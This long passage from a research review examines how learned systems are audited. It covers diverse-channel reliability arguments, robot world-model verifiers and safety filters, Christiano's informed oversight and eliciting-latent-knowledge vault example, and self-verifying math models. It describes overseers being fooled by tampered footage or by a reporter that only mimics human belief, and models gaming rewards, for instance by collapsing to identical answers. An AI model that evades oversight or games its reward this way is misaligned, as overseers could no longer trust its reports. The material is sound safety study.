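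In another experiment, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. When the researchers compared the programs, every fault they found came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five of these faults appeared in only one program, because the teams had filled the gaps differently, and two appeared in two programs. So a separate team gave some protection even against a defective specification.

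Bishop reports that writing two specifications is of uncertain value against common design faults, and that the two documents may describe different systems. More formal notation did reduce faults caused by gaps and ambiguities. Giving the teams different programming languages made little difference to how often they made the same mistakes. That result may not apply to network architectures, but it is a reason not to assume that visible differences between two systems produce different errors.

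### A complex system with a monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give an exact argument for one kind of separate auditor. The argument arose from the difficulty of assessing the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station has two systems, each able to shut down the reactor on its own. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was that the system fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and is far simpler.

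If both systems were complex and each failed once in 1,000 demands, nobody could safely multiply the figures and claim one failure in a million, because separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult cases. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by using a different kind of probability for the simple channel. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let pB be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that would make it fail on some demand. Then

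P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= pA × pB.

The first line holds because a perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. It is an upper limit because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The last line depends on B's imperfection being a property of its whole design, so that once pA is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that A will fail on a particular demand.

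In practice nobody knows pA or pB exactly, and an assessor's estimates of them may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, which would cast doubt on B as well. Littlewood and Rushby put every such common cause into one probability, C, and assume that the system always fails if a common cause is present:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

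They suggest that a well-designed system could support values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB. The product pA × pB is then also 1 in 100,000, so the total is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from what the channels share. If engineers improved both pA and pB to 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000. British guidance for nuclear systems recommends that assessors never claim a figure below 1 in 100,000 for common causes, however good the evidence looks.

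The argument gives little support to using a second large neural network as the auditor. "Perfect" here means only that the channel never has a critical failure, however long it runs, but even that is believable only for something very simple or proved correct, preferably both. A learned world model almost certainly has some fault, so its pB is close to 1, and a developer can claim almost no credit for it under the formula. It may still catch many failures, but the developer would need other evidence to say how many. A better candidate for B is a short program that stops a robot arm whenever it exceeds a fixed speed.

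An aircraft in flight cannot simply shut down, so Littlewood and Rushby also analyse a *monitored architecture*. The complex channel does all the work, and the monitor only raises an alarm, which tells other systems to take over. The rate of undetected failures is at most

M + F × pB,

where F is the complex channel's failure rate, pB is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M covers failures in parts they share, such as sensors. If the complex channel breaks a safety rule once in 100,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the second term is one undetected failure in 100 million hours. Aviation guidelines at the time already allowed for such pairs. They suggested that a system needing the highest level of assurance, Level A, could combine a main channel developed to the less demanding Level C with a monitor developed to Level A.

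A monitor can be sound in itself and still fail its purpose. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. A separate device was monitoring the fuel level and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore this device's warnings unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them had a fault that the warning computer did not count as a failure. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this rule to prevent false alarms, but it made the monitor depend on the system it was monitoring.

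False alarms can be dangerous too. In May 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor was programmed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as impossible and to reset the data connection, on the assumption that it was faulty, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor followed its specification exactly, so proving it correct would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking a monitor's rules from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe, rather than from the requirements for individual components. For the A340 that would have meant checking how the fuel was distributed among the tanks.

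### A robot verifier trained apart from the policy

Simple rules can limit a robot's speed, but they cannot easily detect a cup slipping from its gripper. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a separately trained world model to detect such failures. Its policy observes the scene, then commits to a sequence of up to 50 movements, lasting about five seconds, without observing again until the sequence ends. If the cup slips at step 15 of 50, the robot carries out the remaining 35 steps as though it still held the cup.

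The verifier monitors those steps as they run. A visual encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the world model predicts what those numbers should be over the next few steps if the remaining movements have their intended effect. A small network computes a risk score from how the predictions differ from the actual images over time. If the score crosses a threshold, the policy takes a new observation and replaces the rest of the sequence. In the paper's illustration, the score crosses the threshold at step 20 and the new movements begin at step 23. The encoder and the world model stay frozen, so nothing the policy learns can change them.

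Liu and colleagues tested the system on simulated household tasks and deliberately disturbed some runs. With false alarms set to occur in about 5% of successful runs, the verifier caught 77.9% of the disturbances in time for a correction. The best detector based on the policy's own signals caught 68.6%. A version of the verifier that did not use the robot's planned movements caught only 48.6%, so the verifier's advantage depended on that information.

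Another test suggests that the verifier's errors differ from the policy's. In runs without added disturbances, the researchers recorded whether the policy was uncertain about its movements and whether the world model predicted a high risk.

| Policy uncertain? | World model sees high risk? | Share of runs | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 52% | 25.2% |
| Yes | No | 14% | 10.2% |
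| No | Yes | 25% | 48.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 9% | 16.2% |

The world model flagged 64.6% of all failures. The policy was confident in 73.6% of failures, and the world model flagged 66% of those (48.4% of all failures). It therefore caught the failures that the policy's own uncertainty missed about as often as it caught failures in general, which is roughly what we would expect if the two signals' errors were unrelated. Neither signal flagged the remaining quarter of failures.

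The full system completed 36.1% of tasks, against 27.6% for a policy that looked again at regular intervals and made almost the same number of decisions per task. Better timing from the verifier accounted for 3.9 points of the 8.5-point difference. The rest came from rewriting the movements better and giving the policy a memory of earlier steps.

These results support having a verifier, but they do not directly test whether it should be separate from the trainer. The policy learned from human demonstrations, not inside a world model, so it could not have adapted to a world model's errors. Liu and colleagues also did not compare their verifier with one that had trained the policy. The separation is also incomplete, because the network that produces the risk score receives a summary of the policy's features. The statistical guarantee covers only unnecessary first alarms in successful runs like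 those used to set the threshold. It does not bound how many failures the verifier misses, and all the evidence comes from simulation.

### What a second model costs

This verifier has fairly little overhead. It adds 88.4 million parameters, and the full system takes 1.18 times as long as the policy alone. Building a separate world model that can judge whole attempts, as WorldGym does, takes much more work. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) used more than 12,000 hours of data to train a world model specifically for evaluating robot policies. It also ran over 324,000 simulated attempts with seven world models to work out how such a model should be designed.

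The second model may also be a worse auditor. Training both models on all the robot recordings avoids splitting them, but then the models' data is no longer separate. Building the verifier separately from the policy can also make it less accurate. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) found that a verifier that made its predictions in the policy's own internal representation led to more successes, with fewer calls to the policy, than one that used general-purpose visual features.

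A weak auditor can be a burden even if its misses are unrelated to the trainer's. Suppose a well-trained robot makes 1,000 attempts, of which 10 are dangerous. An auditor that catches 8 of them but also flags 5% of the safe attempts will raise about 50 false alarms, and someone must investigate all 58 alarms to find the 8 real ones. As better training makes dangerous attempts rarer, a larger share of the alarms will be false. When the auditor acts on its own alarms, its errors can also make the robot fail. CheckVLA's interventions spoiled 2.1% of undisturbed runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

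Paying for a second model doesn't guarantee different errors either. Wang and colleagues note that many recent systems depend on large video models such as Cosmos, which developers adapt to their own robots. Two companies could each adapt Cosmos with their own staff, budget and recordings, and both models could still inherit the same error in predicting how a wet glass slides across a table.

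## The case for one model that is cautious where it is unsure

A second world model is expensive and may inherit the same errors as the first. Some researchers would rather make the first model more cautious. A world model tends to be least accurate, and easiest to exploit, where it has little data. If developers can estimate how wrong each prediction is likely to be, they can train the policy to avoid relying on the doubtful ones, and an audit can flag any policy that still does. The finished policy would then stay where the model is accurate, so developers could use the same model to train and audit it.

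### Charging the policy for uncertainty

The simplest method changes the reward. For taking action a in situation s, the policy receives

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where r is the ordinary reward, u is an estimate of how wrong the model's prediction is, and λ sets how much that matters. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed this for policies that learn entirely from recorded data.

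Suppose the delivery robot can go along the corridor, through the loading bay, or up the ramp. Its recordings cover the corridor well but contain few trips by the other two routes. The loading bay has a locked gate that the model does not predict.

| Route | Model's prediction | Estimated error over the route | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 5 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 7 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 7 |
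| Loading bay | 9 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ramp | 8 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 8 |

Without a penalty, training picks the loading bay. With λ = 2 it picks the corridor, which is much better. But the loading bay still scores 6 though its true value is 2, so the score would be a poor basis for certifying a policy that chose it. Keeping every score at or below the true value requires a λ of at least 4.7, so certifying a policy can take more caution than choosing one. Both values of λ also rule out the ramp, which is the best route, because the robot has seldom used it. If the estimated error for the loading bay had been 0.2, the same as for the corridor, no value of λ would have changed the original choice.

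Yu and colleagues prove that a penalised score can be a reliable lower limit on the true one. With rewards between 0 and 1, shrinking as before by a factor γ per step, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total. A one-step error of size d can then misstate the value of the next situation by at most d/(1 − γ). If u is never smaller than the true error, setting λ = γ/(1 − γ) subtracts at least as much as the model could have overstated. With γ = 0.9, λ is 9. Let U(π) be the total of the estimated errors that policy π meets in the model, with later steps counting for less. Then

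J(π, T) ≥ J(π, T̂) − λU(π).

Training looks for the policy π̂ that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. The model can understate the value of any other policy π by at most λU(π), and the penalty takes off another λU(π), so

J(π̂, T) ≥ J(π, T) − 2λU(π).

The trained policy can lose to another only by as much as the other relies on doubtful predictions.

The proof requires the error estimate u to be at least as large as the true error for every situation and action, and nobody has such an estimate for a real robot. Yu and colleagues trained several networks, each predicting the next state and how much it might vary, and used the largest predicted variation as u. They acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees", and set λ by hand.

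The penalty still worked fairly well, raising the average score in 11 of 12 combinations of simulated walking robot and recorded data. It also left the policy able to do more than copy its data. In a separate test, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, although the recordings showed it running straight ahead. The policy scored about 14 without the penalty and 2,531 with it, while the best attempt in the recordings scored 2,312.

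*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a penalty of this form as a common remedy, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts it for training real robots.

### Ending the trial at unfamiliar actions

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) took a stricter approach at about the same time. A detector labels a pair of situation and action as known only if it can guarantee that the model's one-step error is at most α, and as unknown otherwise. If the policy tries an unknown pair, the simulation moves it to a halt state, where it stays and collects a large negative reward at every step.

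For rewards between −R and R, any policy's score in this pessimistic model can exceed its true score by at most

2γRα/(1 − γ)²,

plus a term for errors in the starting situations. This holds for *any* policy, including one that training has pushed towards the model's errors. That is the best argument for letting one model do both jobs, because a developer could trust the score of a policy trained in the very model that produced it.

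The limit is useful only over short horizons. With R = 1, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the score can be too high by 1.8 when the best possible total is 10. With γ = 0.99, which means looking about 100 steps ahead, it can be too high by 198 when the best possible total is 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

The guarantee also assumes a detector that can certify the model's accuracy. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks from different starting weights and called a state-action pair unknown if any two networks' predictions for it differed by more than a tuned threshold. They tested the method on four simulated walking robots. Without the halt state, the policies for three of the robots improved and then deteriorated after a few hundred updates, whereas with it they improved almost steadily. The score inside the pessimistic model also followed the true score closely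 and never greatly exceeded it. An audit in that model would therefore have estimated the true score roughly correctly, unlike an audit in Ha and Schmidhuber's low-temperature model of Take Cover.

A halt state makes the result depend heavily on the behavior recorded in the training data. The four-legged robot scored 3,663 when trained on recordings of a half-trained policy, but 1,001 when trained on recordings of random movement. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid a loss of this kind. Yu and colleagues see their softer penalty as an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to states the data covers. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder halt, which ends the simulated trial with no further reward instead of a punishment.

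### Safety filters inside a world model

A monitor can use the same idea while the robot is working. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter for failures that are easy to see but hard to define in advance, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. The filter works on z, the compressed description of the scene that the world model computes from camera images. A small classifier ℓ(z) is negative if the failure has already happened. The researchers then train a value function to satisfy, approximately,

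V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the model's prediction of the next scene after action a. V is negative if the robot has already failed, or if the model predicts that it will fail whatever it does. In one simulated run, two blocks had fallen over by step 28, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. During use, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If V would fall below a threshold, it substitutes the action that keeps V highest.

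In one test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The policy learned to do this inside a world model, and the filter used a frozen copy of the same model. Over 50 trials, a red block fell 36% of the time without the filter and 20% with it. In all the other trials with the filter, the arm lifted the green block safely.

The filter could help because many of the policy's failures were probably not blind spots. The training reward favored lifting the block and penalized toppling the others, and the policy had learned to lift the block even when that knocked another over. A filter that treats every topple as unacceptable can prevent only the ones the model predicts, so topples it fails to predict may explain part of the remaining 20%. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly computed filter would give assurance only relative to the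 data behind the world model and the classifier.

Missing data can make such a filter too strict or too lenient. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a model of a car on recordings without right turns, the filter classified situations that needed a right turn as unrecoverable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe the more dangerous error, leniency, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They trained their model without recordings of a car entering a certain forbidden area. When the simulated car drove in, the model's next image showed it somewhere safe, so the filter did not detect the danger.

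Their filter, UNISafe, treats an unfamiliar prediction as a failure. It replaces ℓ(z) with the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ(ε − u), where u is the uncertainty of the last prediction, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling constant. Once u exceeds ε, the new value is negative whatever ℓ(z) is, so the filter steers away from unfamiliar situations as it does from spills.

Seo and colleagues calculate u from several networks that each predict a range of possible next scenes. They measure the spread of all the predictions pooled and subtract the average spread within each network's predictions. If every network predicts the same wide range, as for a coin toss, u is zero. If each network makes a definite prediction but the predictions conflict, u is large. MOPO's measure would be high for the coin toss, even though more data would not make the toss more predictable.

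They set ε with held-out recordings, so that new recordings of the same kind will rarely exceed it. As with CheckVLA, the guarantee limits false alarms, not misses. In a test with a simulated car whose recordings contained no failures, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of the unsafe situations. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced that to 43%.

Seo and colleagues also had a simulated arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top one falling off, from 1,000 starting positions.

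| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Nakamura and colleagues' filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with MOPO's measure of uncertainty | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe treats unfamiliar predictions as failures, which removed a third of the failures that the older filter allowed. In a test with a real robot arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, and fewer toppled it with UNISafe than with the older filter. They caution that a model can also be wrong in situations that look familiar.

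### Limiting how far training trusts the simulator

Large video models make it harder to compare several networks' predictions, so recent methods look for other signs that a prediction is unreliable. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) limits how long errors have to build up by starting some simulated trials just before a critical moment, such as a grasp that the current policy tends to miss. A trial that started from the beginning might already have gone wrong by the time it reached the grasp.

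On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for robot arms, Jiang and colleagues gave each method 2,500 trials in the benchmark itself per group of tasks. Their starting policy succeeded 40.5% of the time, and using the trials directly for reinforcement learning raised that to 44.6%. WMPO, an earlier method that uses the trials to build a world model and then relies on it throughout, reached 50.9%, and WoVR reached 69.5%. On three tasks with a real Franka arm, WoVR raised the success rate from 51.1% to 80.0%, while WMPO reached 64.5%.

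Not all of this is due to caution. WoVR also has a better video model than WMPO, and it saves 1,000 of its 2,500 trials to update that model halfway through with fresh measurements of the improved policy's behaviour. Jiang and colleagues give no limit on how much the remaining errors could distort training.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, estimate the reliability of each short stretch of simulated video. They had a world model predict the results of recorded actions, compared its video with what the cameras had really seen, and trained a network to predict the size of the mismatch. During training that network gives each stretch a score H between 0 and 1, and the reward R becomes

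R̂ = (1 − αH) · R.

With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, a success gets a reward of 0.85 instead of 1. A reward of zero stays at zero, so the method reduces the reward for imaginary successes but does not correct for imaginary failures.

Chen and colleagues asked people to label 50 segments of video. Their network gave the faulty segment a worse score than the fault-free one in about 94% of pairs. A standard measure of image quality did so in only 31%, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture did not indicate a correct prediction.

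HaWMPO raised average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks from 48.7% to 63.7%. Without the reliability score, the same world model reached 60.9%. On a real G1 humanoid robot, the policy trained with HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 27 for the original policy. This is encouraging, but the five extra successes could easily be luck. HaWMPO is also arguably not a single cautious model, since its reliability score comes from a separate network trained on real recordings.

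### Making the audit look for trouble

A model can capture a risk and still give a misleadingly good result. If a robot drops an open bag from a height, the contents may or may not spill, and a single simulated video may show no spill. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for a video that shows the failure. The video models it uses start from random noise, which completely determines the video for a given scene and action. A vision-language model rates how clearly the video shows a specified failure, such as "the coffee beans spill", and the method adjusts the noise to raise that rating. A second term keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because otherwise the search produces implausible videos.

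The world model reproduced 54% of 100 recorded failures from six real manipulation tasks without steering, and 94% with it. The team then used the same method to improve a policy, taking 40 successful demonstrations of each task and giving a tenth of the usual weight to any in which steering could produce a failure. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71% over 20 trials per task. The method therefore helps with both training and auditing, but only for failures that the model can already represent. A driving model that had not been trained on collisions could not produce one even when steered towards it.

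*SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to check its own simulations. The network can predict video from a robot's actions and infer actions from video. After each short stretch of simulation, it infers the actions from the video it generated, and the trial stops if they differ too much from the actions the policy commanded. For example, the policy might command an arm to move left while the video shows it standing still.

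The team compared simulated and real success rates for seven policies that clear a table. The correlation was 0.871 when every simulated trial ran to the end and 0.929 when the check could stop trials early, though it stopped only about 5% of them. But like CheckVLA's policy, these seven had not trained inside the simulator.

### What caution costs

A safety filter can reduce failures by stopping the robot from doing its task. In the test with the red and green blocks, Nakamura and colleagues also tried SQRL, an older filter that blocks an action if the estimated risk exceeds a limit. Tightening the limit from 0.1 to 0.05 cut the share of trials with a toppled block from 28% to 22%, but the share in which the arm failed to finish rose from 4% to 70%. The most cautious version of UNISafe had the fewest failures of all, so an auditor who counted only failures would have ranked it first, but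 it completed fewer tasks than the robot with no filter. Stopping can also be dangerous, as when a car halts in a motorway lane.

Too much caution can also make an audit less accurate. When Tseng and colleagues halved their threshold, the check stopped 10% of trials instead of 5%. On the task the simulator had trained on, the correlation with real results fell from 0.984 to 0.941 and the ranking of policies got worse, because the check had begun to cut off trials that would have succeeded. But on an unfamiliar version of the task, the stricter threshold raised the correlation from 0.870 to 0.902.

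Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty in training. A mild discount (α = 0.3) worked best on two groups of tasks, but on the third the policy succeeded 61.6% of the time, compared with 64.0% with no discount. Increasing α to 1 raised success on that group to 66.2%. They could tell which setting was best only by running the trained policies in the benchmark and counting the successes.

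## The case for an auditor that knows what the policy knows

A cautious world model keeps a policy away from situations that the model has little data about. It does not help when the policy has information about a danger and the auditor lacks it.

Suppose the delivery robot has a wheel sensor that detects ice, while its auditor watches only video, in which the ice is invisible. The robot goes up the ramp 100 times, and on 10 of those trips the ramp is icy. Every trip looks the same on video, so the auditor must either pass all 100 and miss 10 dangerous ones, or reject all 100 and raise 90 false alarms. A second auditor, built by other people from other recordings, does no better if it watches the same video. Let p(x) be the probability of danger given what the auditor sees, x. Averaged over everything it might see, the error rate of any such auditor is at least

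E[min(p(x), 1 − p(x))],

which is 10% here. Only more information, such as the wheel reading, can lower that limit.

Separating the auditor from the policy can remove blind spots, but it can also create them if the auditor loses access to useful information. For example, CheckVLA's robot verifier detected far fewer disturbances when it was not given the robot's planned movements.

### Informed oversight

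Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, called this the problem of informed oversight. The question is how to train an AI system both to act and to provide information that helps an overseer evaluate its actions. In one of his examples, an AI is supposed to create original art. If it copies an obscure painting, an overseer who has never seen that painting will probably mark the copy as original. A smarter overseer may not do much better, because altering one painting takes far less work than searching every painting it might have come from.

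In a later example with higher stakes, an agent defends a computer system from attackers. If the agent has found a security hole and the overseer has not, the overseer cannot tell a configuration that closes the hole from one that leaves it open.

If the overseer can't tell an original painting from a copy and also supplies the training reward, both get the same reward. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce, which is usually the copy.

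Christiano's remedy is for the overseer to question the agent. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* compares the overseer to a boss who questions an employee about a report, or a tax auditor who goes through a company's expenses. The agent learns to explain its actions in as much detail as the overseer wants. The overseer thoroughly examines a random sample of these explanations and punishes the agent severely if any seem subversive. This works only to the extent that the explanations match the computation that produced the action. If the agent makes up a story about a painting's composition and the overseer finds it convincing, training will reward the story as it would a true explanation.

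### The vault and the reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this problem more precise in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They say a model "knows" a fact if it must have worked out that fact to make its predictions.

Christiano and his co-authors imagine an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. A *predictor* takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another model imitates people's judgements of such footage, and a search picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best. Some of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. They approve of installing more cameras but don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might make the footage from every camera misleading. They also dislike the idea of adding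 ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

A predictor that correctly predicts footage from a tampered camera must have taken the tampering into account. The researchers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The same predictor then helps choose the actions and audit them.

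People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. But two different reporters would get all of those cases right: a *direct translator*, which outputs what the predictor has inferred, and a *human simulator*, which outputs what a person would believe after watching the footage.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
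|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond | No | Yes |

Nobody could reliably label undetectable tampering, so the training data contain no examples of it, and nothing in the data favours the direct translator over the human simulator. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them. A tool meant to make up for what an auditor doesn't know can therefore end up with the same blind spots.

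Direct translation may also be hard to define. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault or in the robber's bag. The predictor might instead record what occupies each point in space, so the reporter would have to search those points for the diamond. That conversion is simple, but a predictor with no concept resembling a diamond would be much harder to translate.

Richer training data helps only up to a point. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to deceive other people who are watching, and then labels the footage truthfully. The camera software has a hundred weaknesses, and the operator exploits one that the observers don't think of. A reporter that imitates those observers gets the case wrong, but one that imitates a tireless observer who checks all hundred weaknesses gets it right. This second reporter would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no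 person understands. Christiano and colleagues find a similar gap even when AI assistants help people learn such facts, because training a predictor may discover a fact more easily than any assistant can explain it.

These counterexamples are hypothetical, so they don't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. The researchers reject a strategy as soon as one conceivable case defeats it, because they want a method that keeps working however capable models become. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gave an honourable mention to a strategy that uses pairs of worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers differ. A dishonest reporter might still earn that reward by varying its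 answers with the hidden facts in some useless way.

Even a perfectly honest reporter is limited to the information in the predictor. If a world model of a maze treats a solid wall as passable, its honest reporter will report that the way is clear. Most of the model exploitation in the earlier robot and game experiments came from errors of this kind, which honest reporting would not expose.

### A model that learned to check its own proofs

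Having a model audit its own work has worked in practice in mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write proofs in ordinary language and to grade them. An answer key is little use for grading proofs, because many have no final number to check, and a correct number can follow from a faulty argument.

The team, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, began with the *verifier*, which grades proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. If the experts' score was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier earned

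1 − |s′ − s|.

This left a loophole because the verifier could earn full marks on a bad proof by giving the right low score and inventing the flaw. The experts therefore also graded the verifier's written analyses, and the team trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those grades. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so inventing a flaw lowered the reward even when the proof's score was right. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. But the meta-verifier that measured this rise had also supplied part of the reward, so the 0.96 may overstate the improvement.

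The *generator*, which writes the proofs, started from the verifier's weights. It had to produce a proof and then an assessment of that proof, for a reward of

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score for it, and m is a meta-verification score for the written assessment. The generator earns 0 if it submits a worthless proof and rates it perfect, up to 0.24 if it accurately rates the proof worthless, and up to 1 if it submits a correct proof with an accurate assessment. Before this training, the generator tended to rate its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

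Better proofs contain subtler errors, which take experts longer to label. In the last two rounds of training, the team replaced the experts with an automatic process:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. Repeated meta-verification checks every analysis that reports a flaw, and a majority decides whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof receives that score. If no reported flaw survives, it receives 1. The process discards unclear cases.

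Repeating the analysis helps catch flaws that the verifier notices only sometimes. If each analysis has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, eight independent analyses will all miss it about 6% of the time. But if the verifier can never recognise a flaw, no number of analyses will catch it, and the next verifier will then learn from a false label. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in their quality checks.

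For the hardest contests, the model kept 64 candidate proofs of each problem and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best of them until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

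The self-audit also agreed well with the experts. The fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the generator usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. The model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but its own final verifier graded that comparison, so the contest results are much better evidence.

### Training on agreement alone

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model without any expert labels. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answered each math problem 32 times. The most common answer became the label, and every attempt that agreed with it received a reward of 1.

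At first this worked surprisingly well. On two of three training sets, the model roughly matched the peak accuracy of one trained on true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy on separate test problems peaked after 400–600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. Agreement jumped at the same point. The model had begun to write essentially random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

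A small example shows why agreement can help at first. Suppose a model answers 100 problems many times each. On 60 of them it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 40 it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. Its accuracy is

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%.

Rewarding agreement makes the most common answer to each problem more common, until the model gives it every time. Accuracy rises to 60% and stops there, while agreement reaches 100% on every problem, including the 40 that the model now always gets wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that training on a majority vote drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

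In the example, accuracy never falls because the model still treats each problem separately. The collapse comes when the model learns to give the same answer to every problem, which also produces perfect agreement. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is optimal under the reward, and it may be easier to learn than mathematics.

More recent work has found similar failures. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, agreement rose much faster under majority voting than under true labels, without a matching gain in accuracy. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that came to answer 0 to every problem, although right answers still appeared in its reasoning.

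Rahman and colleagues also found that some models learn useful reasoning from rewards based on their own outputs. Qwen models did so in mathematics and science, where their earlier training had been strong, while Llama models did not. A small Llama model succeeded after the team trained it on more mathematical text and then on worked reasoning. Training it only on finished solutions to the same problems did not work.

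### What the outside labels contribute

| Method | What earns reward | Outside labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Agreement with the model's most common answer | None | Early gains, then collapse on the hardest set |
| Zhou | Approval from the same model acting as judge | None | Approval rose, accuracy did not |
| Shao and colleagues | The verifier's score and an accurate self-assessment | Expert grades for proofs and for analyses | High contest scores from expert graders |

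These methods differ in too many ways to tell from the table which differences matter. DeepSeekMath-V2 is a different model on a different task, and its verifier has to identify a flaw that another check can examine. Comparisons within each study are better evidence. On DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues' model kept improving with true answers but collapsed without them. The inflated approval in Zhou's study likewise disappeared once the reward came from an answer key.

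The labels do not need to cover every case. Shao and colleagues used no new human labels in their last two rounds, but by then the verifier had already learned from experts what counts as a flaw. Majority voting has no such outside standard, so it scores the model's most common answer as correct even when it is wrong. A few labels can also help without being used for training. Shafayat and colleagues say that a small set of problems with true answers can reliably show when to stop training, before the collapse.

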